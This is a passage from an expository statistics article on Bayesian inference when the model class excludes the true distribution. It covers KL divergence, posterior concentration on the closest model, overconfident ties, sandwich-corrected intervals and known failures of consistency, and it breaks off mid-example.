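# Bayesian inference when the model leaves out the truth

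## What it means for a Bayesian model to leave out the truth

In Bayesian inference, a learner assigns probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses and, as data comes in, shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data best. The method assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. This is rarely the case in applied work, and statisticians call a set with no true hypothesis misspecified. More data does not fix the problem, because the learner normally becomes certain of the hypothesis that fits best by one particular measure, and that hypothesis can be a poor guide to what the learner wanted to know.

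### An example with two hypotheses

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector checking whether a restaurant takes the legal precautions against food poisoning. She orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella with a strip, which she trusts completely. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes test positive.

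Her set of hypotheses, or model class, has two members. A parameter θ, the infection rate, tells them apart: it is either 0.01 or 0.20. The prior is the probability she gives each hypothesis before testing, say one half. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, which for five independent positives is θ⁵. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all hypotheses, p(data), so that the results add up to one:

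p(θ | data) = p(θ) × p(data | θ) / p(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the data.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen, θ = 0.01 | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000003 |
| Careless kitchen, θ = 0.20 | 0.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 |

To forecast the sixth dish, the inspector averages the two infection rates, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive distribution, and it gives a positive result a probability of almost exactly 0.20, even though all five dishes so far were positive.

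### Why Bayes' rule cannot find a missing hypothesis

The inspector then realizes that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case every test comes out positive whatever is on the plate. This third hypothesis gives the five positives a likelihood of 1, over three thousand times their likelihood under the careless-kitchen hypothesis. But it was not on her list, so its prior is effectively zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero. A hundred more positives would push the probability of a careless kitchen still closer to 1 and leave the probability of contaminated strips at zero. If she had given contamination a prior of one in a thousand, the same five results would have raised its probability to 86%.

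Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses in a model but does not assess whether they include the truth. Kriegler (2007) notes in *Updating and Testing Beliefs* that applying the rule to a collection of models presupposes with certainty that an accurate one is among them. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out that a learner whose prior excludes the truth will still be certain in advance that its posterior will settle on the truth. This follows from a classical theorem by Joseph Doob, under which the posterior settles on the truth, given mild conditions, except for data to which the prior gives probability zero.

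The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths, which he called Cromwell's rule. One way to follow it is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". But a catch-all makes no definite prediction, so it has no definite likelihood. If the inspector gives it a prior probability of 1%, the posterior probability of the careless kitchen stays near one if the unknown alternatives make five positives nearly impossible, but drops to about 1.6% if they make five positives nearly inevitable. She can't tell from the data which is the case. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknown quantities. The individual posteriors then have no numerical value, but the ratio between those of the two kitchens is still about 3.2 million to one. When a new hypothesis turns up, the inspector separates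 it from the catch-all and keeps the old ratios.

Gelman and Shalizi are less hopeful about adding a "none of the above" hypothesis. They argue that even if someone could compute its likelihood, including it would change the posterior substantially. They prefer to distinguish the "Bayesian agent" from the statistician, whom textbooks tend to treat as one. The agent is a fictional learner that uses only Bayes' rule and is certain that some θ is exactly true. The statistician doesn't have to follow either restriction, and after five positives in a row can wonder whether the strips are faulty.

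### A poor prior and a wrong model class

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the standard definition. A model class is correctly specified if some value of θ yields exactly the distribution that the data came from, and misspecified otherwise. The definition applies whether the data or the model is at fault. A few wild measurements, for example, may be errors, or they may be good data from a process with a component that the model lacks.

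Misspecification in this sense is a different fault from a badly chosen prior, and the difference shows up as data accumulates. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, work through the case of measurements that follow a bell curve with unknown mean θ and known variance 1. With a bell-curve prior for θ of mean μ and variance τ², the posterior mean after n measurements with average ȳ is

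(μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n)

A prior centred on 10 with variance 1 is a bad one when the true mean is 0. If the measurements average 0, the posterior mean is 1 after nine of them and 0.1 after ninety-nine. The prior counts as much as one extra measurement, so the data soon outweigh it.

In a version of the example with a sound prior but a wrong model, the measurements have a variance of 25 and the learner assumes 1. The posterior still converges on the right mean, but the variance of the forecasts settles at 1 because the model class contains no other value. An interval that should contain the next measurement 95% of the time contains it about 30% of the time, whether the learner has seen a thousand observations or a million. As Jewson says, collecting more data generally does not relieve misspecification. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) describes the result as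 growing confidence in an incorrect model. Gelman and Shalizi say the effect on the quantities of scientific interest can be anywhere from non-existent to profound. This example shows both extremes, since the estimate of the mean is sound but the forecasts are useless.

The distinction is not sharp. A prior of exactly zero on some value of θ has the same effect as leaving that value out of the model class. Priors also matter for longer when the learner compares models that each have their own parameters. Each model's likelihood is then an average over its prior, and a very wide prior puts most of its weight on parameter values that predict badly. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, describes the extreme case, the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which the simplest model wins regardless of the data if the prior is sufficiently diffuse.

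### Measuring the distance from the truth

Even if no hypothesis is true, some are less wrong than others, and Bayes' rule ranks them using the log score, which is the penalty −log p(y) that a forecast p receives when the outcome y occurs. With natural logarithms, a positive test gives the careless-kitchen hypothesis a penalty of −log 0.20 = 1.61 and the careful one a penalty of −log 0.01 = 4.61. A hypothesis's log scores over independent observations add up to minus the logarithm of its likelihood. Bayes' rule therefore favors the hypothesis with the lowest total log score minus the logarithm of its prior probability.

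Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, give the usual reasons for choosing this score over others. It is proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. It is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Up to a change of scale, no other score has both properties. Locality is a matter of taste, though, and someone who cares about the size of a mistake may well want a different score.

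The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns the log score into a distance from the truth. It is the average extra penalty that a hypothesis p pays compared with the true distribution q, on data drawn from q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes and becomes an integral for continuous data. Suppose that half of all tests really come out positive. For the careless kitchen,

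KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.20) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.80) = 0.22

and for the careful kitchen the same calculation gives 1.61. The difference of 1.39 per test means that each test multiplies the odds in favour of the careless kitchen by about four on average. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since swapping q and p changes the answer (here from 0.22 to 0.19).

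The closest model, θ*, is the member of the model class with the smallest divergence from the truth. In this example, θ* is the careless kitchen. Under fairly general conditions the posterior concentrates on θ*, even though it gives a probability of 20% to something that happens half the time.

### What the probabilities can still mean

People usually read a posterior probability as the probability that a hypothesis is true. A statistician who knows that every hypothesis under consideration is false cannot read it that way. Olav Benjamin Vassend calls this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018). The problem is common. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with a moderate amount of data could often reject any of them.

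José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named three cases in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), using M for the list of models. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) summarises them. In the M-closed case, the true process is on the list, though nobody knows which model it is. In the M-complete case, the truth is not on the list, but the statistician can write down a fuller model that expresses her beliefs and use the listed models as simpler stand-ins. In the M-open case, the truth is not on the list and she cannot write down a fuller model because she lacks the time, expertise or computing power. Vehtari and Ojanen doubt that the M-closed case, taken literally, occurs much outside computer simulations.

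Researchers disagree about what "the truth" means in the M-open case. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) defines the "data-generating process" subjectively, as the distribution the modeller would settle on after unlimited reflection, which any practical model only approximates. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) reserves M-open for outcomes that no random process generates, though it acknowledges that the term has no precise definition. Under that reading there is no true distribution q, so the KL divergence from the truth is undefined. Most of the theory needs q, so the working definition is the weaker one, in which a true distribution exists but lies outside the model class.

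*Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) restates Bernardo and Smith's view that assigning probabilities to models makes no sense outside the M-closed case. Most practitioners do it anyway. Mattei offers them a defensible interpretation, that a model's posterior probability is the probability that it is the most useful one in the set. His analogy is the ideal gas law, which is false of every real gas but still worth using. Vassend proposes two interpretations and argues that they are equivalent. In one, the probability measures belief that a hypothesis is closest to the truth. In the other, it is conditional on the false supposition that some hypothesis on the list is true. A reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), finds the idea basically right but the technical details in need of correction. *Supposition and (Statistical) Models* (Dethier,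 2023) criticizes a related account by the philosopher Jan Sprenger for conflating two kinds of supposition: supposing that something is in fact true, and supposing that it had been true. When a model is already known to be false, the first means ignoring what one knows, and the second means reasoning about a world other than the one the data came from.

Despite these disputes, posterior probabilities still measure relative support within the set of hypotheses. The ratio of two posterior probabilities equals the prior ratio times the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the same data, whether or not either is true. A posterior near one may mean only that a model is, in Mattei's phrase, "less useless than the rest". *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) reports a simulation in which one of two false models received a probability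 of 1 when compared with the other, yet both scored close to zero on an absolute scale, which falls towards zero as a model's estimated KL divergence grows. Mattei quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes as saying that probability theory "does not have the creative imagination to invent new hypotheses for us."

### How statisticians frame the problem now

Jewson's review starts from the premise that neither input to Bayes' rule, the prior or the likelihood, is ever quite right. Nobody has time to state the infinitely many judgements that an exact prior contains, and nobody can model exactly how a large observational data set arose. An analyst therefore computes a working posterior from a working prior and a working likelihood, and the result is useful only if it resembles the posterior that the ideal inputs would have given. For decades, research on robustness concentrated on the prior, which is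 peculiar to Bayesian statistics, but attention has since moved to the likelihood. Some of the newer work tries to justify the posterior without assuming a true model, chiefly by recasting Bayes' rule as the solution to an optimisation problem. The rest changes the update to get more realistic uncertainty estimates or a better target than θ*.

Misspecification can also be deliberate, as when users choose a model they know is too simple because it is easier to design and compute with. *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) starts from such a model and tries to get correct uncertainty from it. Jewson agrees that a better-specified model would remove many of the difficulties, but a richer model can be harder to interpret and slower to compute, and even very complex models may be misspecified.

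### Acting on the posterior

This matters most to someone who has to make a decision. The standard Bayesian rule, as Sosa and colleagues state it, is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss, averaging over the posterior. Suppose the inspector must decide whether to close the restaurant. With her two hypotheses, she should close it unless closing a careful kitchen is more than 3.2 million times as bad as leaving a careless one open. Now suppose she had included the possibility of contaminated strips from the start, giving it one chance in a thousand, independent of how the kitchen is run. If the strips are contaminated, the tests carry no information about the kitchen, and its chance of being careless goes back to one half. With the same five test results, the overall chance that the kitchen is careless is now about 57%, and she should close the restaurant only if closing a careful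 kitchen is less than about 1.3 times as bad as failing to close a careless one. An official who received only the original figure of 0.9999997 could not see the problem. He would also need to know how well the favoured hypothesis had predicted the data. Under that hypothesis, five positives in a row had only one chance in 3,125.

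## Working out where the posterior will settle and how narrow it will be

Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, so on a logarithmic scale the observations add up. For hypotheses a and b and observations y₁ to yₙ,

log posterior odds of a over b = log prior odds + Σ log [p_a(yᵢ) / p_b(yᵢ)]

If the observations are independent and come from a true distribution q, the law of large numbers pulls the average term of the sum towards its expected value. That value is KL(q ‖ p_b) − KL(q ‖ p_a), because the part of each divergence that depends on q alone cancels. After n observations, therefore,

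log posterior odds ≈ log prior odds + n × [KL(q ‖ p_b) − KL(q ‖ p_a)]

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the divergences contribute an amount that grows with n. In a finite model class with a single closest model θ*, the same calculation applies to θ* against each of the other models, so the posterior probability of θ* tends to 1 even if θ* is a poor model.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

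Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner allows only 0.3 and 0.6 as its chance of heads. The two divergences are

KL for 0.3 = 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) = 0.087

KL for 0.6 = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

If the coin is fair, each toss shifts the natural log of the odds by an average of 0.067 in favour of 0.6 over 0.3. Each head doubles the odds for 0.6 and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. A learner who starts with even odds and sees fifty heads in a hundred tosses ends with odds of (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1, for 0.6. A learner who starts with odds of a million to one against 0.6 would need about 207 more tosses, on average, to reach the same odds.

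Odds of 800 to 1 are typical, but they vary a good deal between sets of tosses. If 44 or fewer of the hundred tosses come up heads, which happens about 14% of the time, the learner favours 0.3. With a thousand tosses, the learner favours 0.3 in fewer than one dataset in 2,000.

The same calculation also shows which true processes would lead the posterior to a given hypothesis. The food inspector from the earlier example allows infection rates of 1% (the careful kitchen) and 20% (the careless one). The two hypotheses have equal divergences when the true rate is about 6.6%. Her posterior settles on the 1% hypothesis below that rate and on the 20% hypothesis above it. If the true rate is 10%, the 1% hypothesis is numerically closer, but its divergence is 0.144, compared with 0.037 for the 20% hypothesis. Infected dishes are so improbable under the 1% hypothesis that even a moderate number of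 them rules it out.

### When two hypotheses are equally wrong

If the learner instead allows 0.4 and 0.6 for the same fair coin, the divergences are equal and the term that grows with n vanishes. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work out what happens. Each head moves the log odds up by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and each tail moves them down by the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk. One hypothesis has a posterior above 99% whenever heads and tails differ by 12 or more. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, a difference of about 100 is ordinary. Moderate posteriors therefore become rare as the data accumulate:

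| Number of tosses | Datasets that leave both hypotheses between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

After 10,000 tosses, the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the two hypotheses about nine times in ten. Which one depends on luck, since the tosses carry no information about which hypothesis is better. If the learner keeps tossing the same coin, they will eventually switch from being nearly certain of 0.4 to being nearly certain of 0.6, and later switch back, because a symmetric random walk keeps returning to zero.

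Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that, under mild conditions, if two models fit equally badly, the posterior probability of either one in large samples is close to 0 or close to 1, with an equal chance of each. They propose a bagged posterior, which averages the posteriors from resampled datasets, partly to bring this probability closer to one half in every dataset.

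Two wrong models rarely tie exactly, but a near-tie behaves like a tie until the sample is large enough. Write Δ for the difference between the two divergences and σ for the standard deviation of the log likelihood ratio of a single observation. The expected log odds grow as nΔ and their random variation as σ√n. From the theorem of Huggins and Miller it follows that the worse model is ahead with a probability of about

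Φ(−√n × Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 0.3 and 0.6 as the hypotheses, Δ is 0.067 and σ is 0.63, and the chance that the worse one leads falls to 1% after about 480 tosses. With 0.42 and 0.6, Δ is only 0.0074 and σ is 0.36, so the same level of safety takes about 13,000 tosses.

In Yang and Zhu's comparison of 0.42 with 0.6, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets after 1,000 tosses. The chance of this stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611. Yang and Zhu describe the method as becoming overconfident before it becomes reliable. This happens because 0.42 is too low and 0.6 is too high. If the learner instead compares 0.40 with 0.42, which are both too low, a misleading excess of heads or tails is much less likely, and the posterior settles on the better hypothesis without such reversals.

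A tie between correct models is less severe. Suppose a balance has no bias, and the learner compares two hypotheses, that the bias is negative and that it is positive, without specifying its size. Both hypotheses can come arbitrarily close to the truth, where they make the same predictions. Yang and Zhu show that the posterior probability of a negative bias is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across large datasets. If the learner assumes the measurements are more precise than they are, the probability is more often near 0 or 1. In a tie, it is certain to approach 0 or 1 only when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values.

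### Near-ties in real analyses

Yang and Zhu's interest in ties came from evolutionary biology, where researchers use Bayesian methods to infer family trees of species from DNA. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 using 739 sites in the genome. Probabilities of 100% are now so common that many authors report only the lower ones. Some of the 100% figures must be spurious, because different models of how DNA changes can give near-certainty to contradictory trees when applied to the same data. Yang and Zhu suggest that near-ties between wrong models may be a major reason. This explanation is plausible but not established, since nobody knows the true divergences for real species.

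*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports similar behaviour in two prominent studies. One compared nine versions of the Smets–Wouters model, a standard starting point for the models that central banks use, and gave one version a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of these, some version exceeded 99%, and five different versions did so at least once. The other study used brain scans to ask which of three regions receives the input when people listen to speech. One region had a posterior probability of 1.00, but resampling the 25 participants sometimes produced conclusive evidence for another.

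Resampling only approximates what new data would show, but it does show that the reported 99% depended heavily on the particular sample. Oelrich and colleagues also calculate how much the log odds vary between samples in linear regression. The variation is greatest when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, have many parameters they do not share, or understate the noise in the data. An analyst who compares a few very different models, hoping to cover the possibilities, is therefore especially likely to get an overconfident answer.

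### Larger model classes

The argument for a finite list does not carry over directly to a continuous parameter, because each value of θ has a prior probability of zero and infinitely many values lie close to θ*. Berk (1966) was the first to treat the general problem, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains the hypotheses that best approximate the truth, in the KL sense, among those the prior allows (Shalizi, 2009, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*).

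If the model is correct, the carrier contains only the true value and the posterior converges on it. If the model is wrong, the carrier may contain several points, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them. The coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 behaves the same way. If the learner adds 0.3 as a third hypothesis, its probability goes to zero, while the other two keep alternating as the more probable hypothesis. Berk's conditions on the likelihood and the parameter space were strong, and later work has mostly weakened them.

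*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) covers model classes too rich to describe with any finite number of parameters, such as the set of all smooth curves. It shows that the posterior concentrates around the closest model, and it bounds how fast this happens. The theorem has two main conditions, which correspond to the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule. For the posterior probability of all hypotheses farther than some distance from θ*, the numerator is the total weight of those far hypotheses and the denominator is the total weight of all hypotheses.

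The prior-mass condition keeps the bottom of the fraction from becoming too small by requiring the prior to give enough probability to hypotheses that fit almost as well as θ*. For the posterior to concentrate within a distance ε of θ* after n observations, the prior must give a probability of at least e^(−Lnε²), for some constant L, to hypotheses whose divergence exceeds the minimum by no more than ε². The log likelihood ratio between these hypotheses and θ* must also not vary too much. An ordinary prior density on a few parameters meets the condition easily, but in a space of curves, even a sensible-looking prior may give the region around θ* a probability that shrinks too fast as ε falls.

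The entropy condition keeps the numerator from becoming too large. Each bad hypothesis loses weight exponentially, but if there are exponentially many of them, their combined weight could still matter. Entropy here measures how many groups it takes to cover the hypotheses at a given distance from θ*, where a statistical test must be able to distinguish each group from θ*. The condition requires the number of groups to grow no faster than e^(nε²).

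When the model is misspecified, each group counted must include every mixture of its members, because Bayes' rule averages likelihoods over the whole group, and a mixture may predict better than any single member. A prior that puts weight near θ* therefore does not guarantee that the posterior will concentrate there, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples where it fails to in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

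When the conditions hold, Kleijn and van der Vaart find that the posterior approaches θ* at roughly the best speed the model class would allow if it were correct. They also find that an analyst who estimates an unknown curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve, given suitable conditions on the errors and the prior. This is possible because the closest model still contains the true curve.

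So far the observations have been independent, but stock prices, weather records and text have dependence that is often what the learner wants to understand. Shalizi replaces the KL divergence per observation with a divergence rate, the long-run average amount per unit of time by which the log-likelihood of a hypothesis falls below that of the truth. If this average converges for each hypothesis, and the prior meets further conditions, the posterior density at θ shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between θ's divergence rate and the lowest divergence rate among the available hypotheses.

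Shalizi illustrates this with a process that produces zeros and ones at random, except that every unbroken run of ones has an even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the next digit depends only on the last k digits, for every finite k. None of them is true, because when the last k digits are all ones, they don't show whether the run's length so far is even or odd. But the chains approximate the process ever more closely as k grows. Under Shalizi's conditions, the posterior probability of any fixed k goes to zero, so the posterior keeps shifting to larger k without settling. These conditions involve both the prior and the true process, so Shalizi's methods give no guarantee to someone who can inspect only the prior.

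### How narrow the posterior becomes

The posterior's width matters as well as its location, because people usually expect 95% posterior intervals to contain their target in about 95% of repeated datasets. Statisticians call the actual percentage the coverage. In a correct and sufficiently smooth model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that coverage approaches 95% as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show what happens to this guarantee when the model is wrong.

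In a model with a single parameter θ, let θ̂ be the value that maximizes the likelihood. The result depends on two quantities, V and D. V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, which measures how quickly the average fit gets worse as θ moves away. D is the variance of the score, the slope of log p(y | θ) at θ* for a single observation y. Across all possible observations, the score varies around an average of zero.

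Near its peak, the log-likelihood of n observations looks like a parabola with curvature nV. The posterior is therefore close to a normal distribution centred on θ̂, with variance

1 / (nV)

The true variability of θ̂ comes from a different calculation. At θ̂ the average slope over the sample is zero. At θ* it is some random number s with variance D/n. Since the slope falls by about V for each unit of θ, the distance from θ* to θ̂ is about s/V, which has variance

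D / (nV²)

With several parameters, V and D become matrices and the two formulas become V⁻¹/n and V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n. The second is called the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) traces it to papers by Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982. V and D are equal when the model is correct, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹/n. If the model is wrong, they generally differ, and the posterior has the wrong width even though it is centred correctly.

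Kleijn and van der Vaart prove this for models whose log-likelihood is smooth around a single closest point inside the parameter space. The prior density must be continuous and positive at that point, and the posterior must concentrate at the usual rate of 1/√n.

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that when the true model is unknown, no unbiased estimator of θ* can have a variance smaller than the sandwich covariance. A posterior narrower than this therefore overstates how precisely the data can determine θ*.

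### A normal model with the wrong variance

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the problem with measurements that the learner assumes are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Suppose the true variance is 4. The closest model, θ*, has the correct mean. The log-likelihood of a measurement y is −(y − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so its curvature gives V = 1. The score at θ* is y − θ*, so D is the true variance, 4. The posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the average of the measurements varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of 2/√n.

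A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the average, which is only 0.98 of the true standard deviations. It therefore covers the mean about 67% of the time. With 100 measurements and a nearly flat prior, other true variances give the following results:

| True variance | Posterior standard deviation | Real standard deviation of the average | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
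| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 16% |

The posterior standard deviation is the same in every row because, in this model, it depends on the number of measurements and not on their spread. Taking more measurements does not improve the coverage, because both standard deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√n and their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example with a variance of 25, therefore, the learner's stated uncertainty about the mean was as unreliable as its forecasts.

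Dependence between observations can have the same effect. If someone accidentally enters each of n measurements twice, the learner treats them as 2n independent observations. The posterior variance is then half what it should be, and a nominal 95% interval covers the mean about 83% of the time, even if the measurement variance is known.

A wrong model can still produce an interval of the right width. If the measurements have a variance of 1 but do not follow a bell curve, V and D are both 1, and the interval for the mean has the right coverage in large samples. The interval can also be too wide, as the first row of the table shows. The direction and size of the error depend on how the model is wrong. *Variational bagging* (2025) therefore states only that credible sets from the usual posterior will not, in general, have valid coverage.

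Analysts can estimate V from the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ̂, and D from the average squared score. In the example, the estimate of V is 1 and the estimate of D is roughly the sample variance, which would be close to 4. The corrected 95% interval is then twice as wide as the original. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* argues for replacing the whole posterior with a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with the sandwich covariance. In large samples this substitution generally lowers the average loss of decisions about θ*. Other corrections, such as raising the likelihood to a power, stay closer to Bayes' rule.

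### When the closest model lies on the boundary

The theorem about width assumes that θ* lies inside the range of allowed values. The posterior behaves differently if the truth lies outside this range and θ* is on the edge of the range. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, analyses this case for models in which the log-likelihood and the logarithm of the prior density are both concave, meaning that their graphs never curve upwards.

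Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's prior spreads evenly over chances of heads between 0.6 and 0.9. The closest model is 0.6. Moving θ up from there immediately worsens the fit, at a rate of about 0.42 per unit of θ for each toss, so the posterior density falls off from 0.6 like e^(−0.42n(θ − 0.6)). The width of this exponential curve is proportional to 1/n, whereas a normal posterior's would be proportional to 1/√n. After 10,000 tosses, the learner is 95% sure that the chance of heads lies between 0.6 and about 0.6007. A learner whose prior covered the whole range from 0 to 1 would have a 95% interval near the true value of 0.5, about 0.02 wide, which is almost thirty times as wide as the first learner's.

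When a model has several parameters, the posterior can run into the limit of its allowed range in some directions but not others. Brunel finds that it then narrows at the rate 1/n in the blocked directions and 1/√n in the rest. An unusually narrow posterior near a limit is therefore a reason to check whether that limit is justified.

### What a corrected interval covers

The sandwich covariance corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. A corrected interval covers θ*, which may not be the quantity anyone wanted to know. Suppose a learner fits a bell curve to incomes to find the income of a typical person. The mean and median of a bell curve are the same, so the model gives no reason to distinguish them, but real incomes are skewed. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 65% higher than the median. The closest model is centred on the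 mean income, so with enough data, even a perfectly corrected interval will shrink around the mean and exclude the median.

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024) collects several warnings from researchers who developed these methods, including one in White's 1982 paper that the estimator may or may not converge on the parameters of interest. It also gives an example from economics. An official must set a subsidy for a treatment, and the best subsidy equals the treatment's average effect on the whole population. Economists often estimate such effects from a lottery or another random event that influences who takes the treatment. Under standard assumptions, this method converges on the average effect among people whose choice the event changed. If the treatment has a different average effect on everyone else, a subsidy based on this estimate will be wrong,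 however precise the estimate is.

Andrews and colleagues then ask when a Bayesian who allows for misspecification would still act as if θ* were the quantity of interest. To set aside sampling error, they suppose that she knows the distribution of the data exactly. Within the class of priors they study, her posterior concentrates on θ* only if she believes in advance that the model's error is negligible and still believes that the error is as small as possible after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. If such a prior is changed slightly, the posterior no longer concentrates on θ*. Andrews and colleagues propose intervals centred on θ* that widen as the model's misfit increases and do not shrink to a point however much data the analyst has.

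## Checking whether the posterior reaches the closest model at all

A user who has worked out θ* still needs to know whether the posterior will concentrate around it. It will if the list of hypotheses is short, the data are independent and there are no ties, but it may not in large model classes. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call it "folk wisdom" that the posterior of a wrong model concentrates around the closest hypothesis, and they describe an ordinary regression problem in which it concentrates on much worse ones. They add in the supplementary material that, for independent data, concentration can fail only because the prior gives too little probability to the neighbourhood of θ*, or because the average of many bad hypotheses predicts so well that the posterior need not concentrate on a good one.

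### Too little prior probability near the target

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, study priors that do not exclude the truth. With such a prior, the posterior finds the truth if an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin or a die, but it can fail to for a die with infinitely many faces. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior for such a die that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of a certain geometric distribution. When that distribution generates the rolls, the posterior becomes certain of a different geometric distribution. A neighbourhood here contains every distribution that gives similar probabilities to the first so many faces. Distributions in it can still be far from the true one in KL divergence because of the rare faces.

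Many Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman analysed one that a statistician had proposed for practical use. Each measurement is an unknown quantity θ plus an error, and the learner knows only that the errors are symmetric around zero. The prior for θ is a bell curve. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading probability over whole distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The true errors have a density with three peaks, the tallest at zero. For some such densities, the estimate of θ in large samples is too high by about a fixed amount in half of all datasets and too low by the same amount in the other half. The ordinary mean and median of the measurements both converge on the true θ.

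The explanation is that, in these cases, the learner ends up treating the errors as if they followed the Cauchy distribution exactly. The posterior weight of θ is then roughly proportional to

Π 1 / [1 + (xᵢ − θ)²]

and a Cauchy curve fits the three-peaked data best at two points, one on each side of the truth. The result is a tie like the one between 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin. The flexible prior can't break the tie because a Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions, whose KL divergence from a continuous truth is infinite. The prior therefore gives no probability at all to a neighbourhood of the truth in the KL sense, even though some of its distributions would look just like the truth in a histogram.

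This failure comes from the prior, so the remedy is a different prior. It can occur even when the model class contains the truth, but it is fairly easy to rule out. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, many common priors give enough probability to KL neighbourhoods, including any prior that covers the whole parameter space of a model with finitely many parameters. In the examples below, the prior gives θ* plenty of probability, but the posterior still puts its mass elsewhere.

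### A proved failure in classification

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, prove that the posterior can fail to concentrate around the closest model even if that model has a prior probability just short of 1. Their learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. It has an infinite list of classifiers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which copies one feature. A classifier alone doesn't define a likelihood, so the learner assumes that each one errs with some probability θ that is the same for every input. The prior for θ can be uniform between 0 and 0.5. The prior for the classifiers falls off slowly, roughly as 1/k for the k-th on the list.

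In one version of the construction, 40% of the examples are hard, and on these every classifier is right half the time, independently of the others. On the easy examples, c₀ is always right, and the other classifiers all make the same prediction, which is wrong, say, one time in twelve. The error rate is then 20% for c₀ and 25% for every other classifier, and c₀ is also the closest model in KL divergence. The model is wrong because it assumes a constant error rate, whereas c₀ errs only on hard examples.

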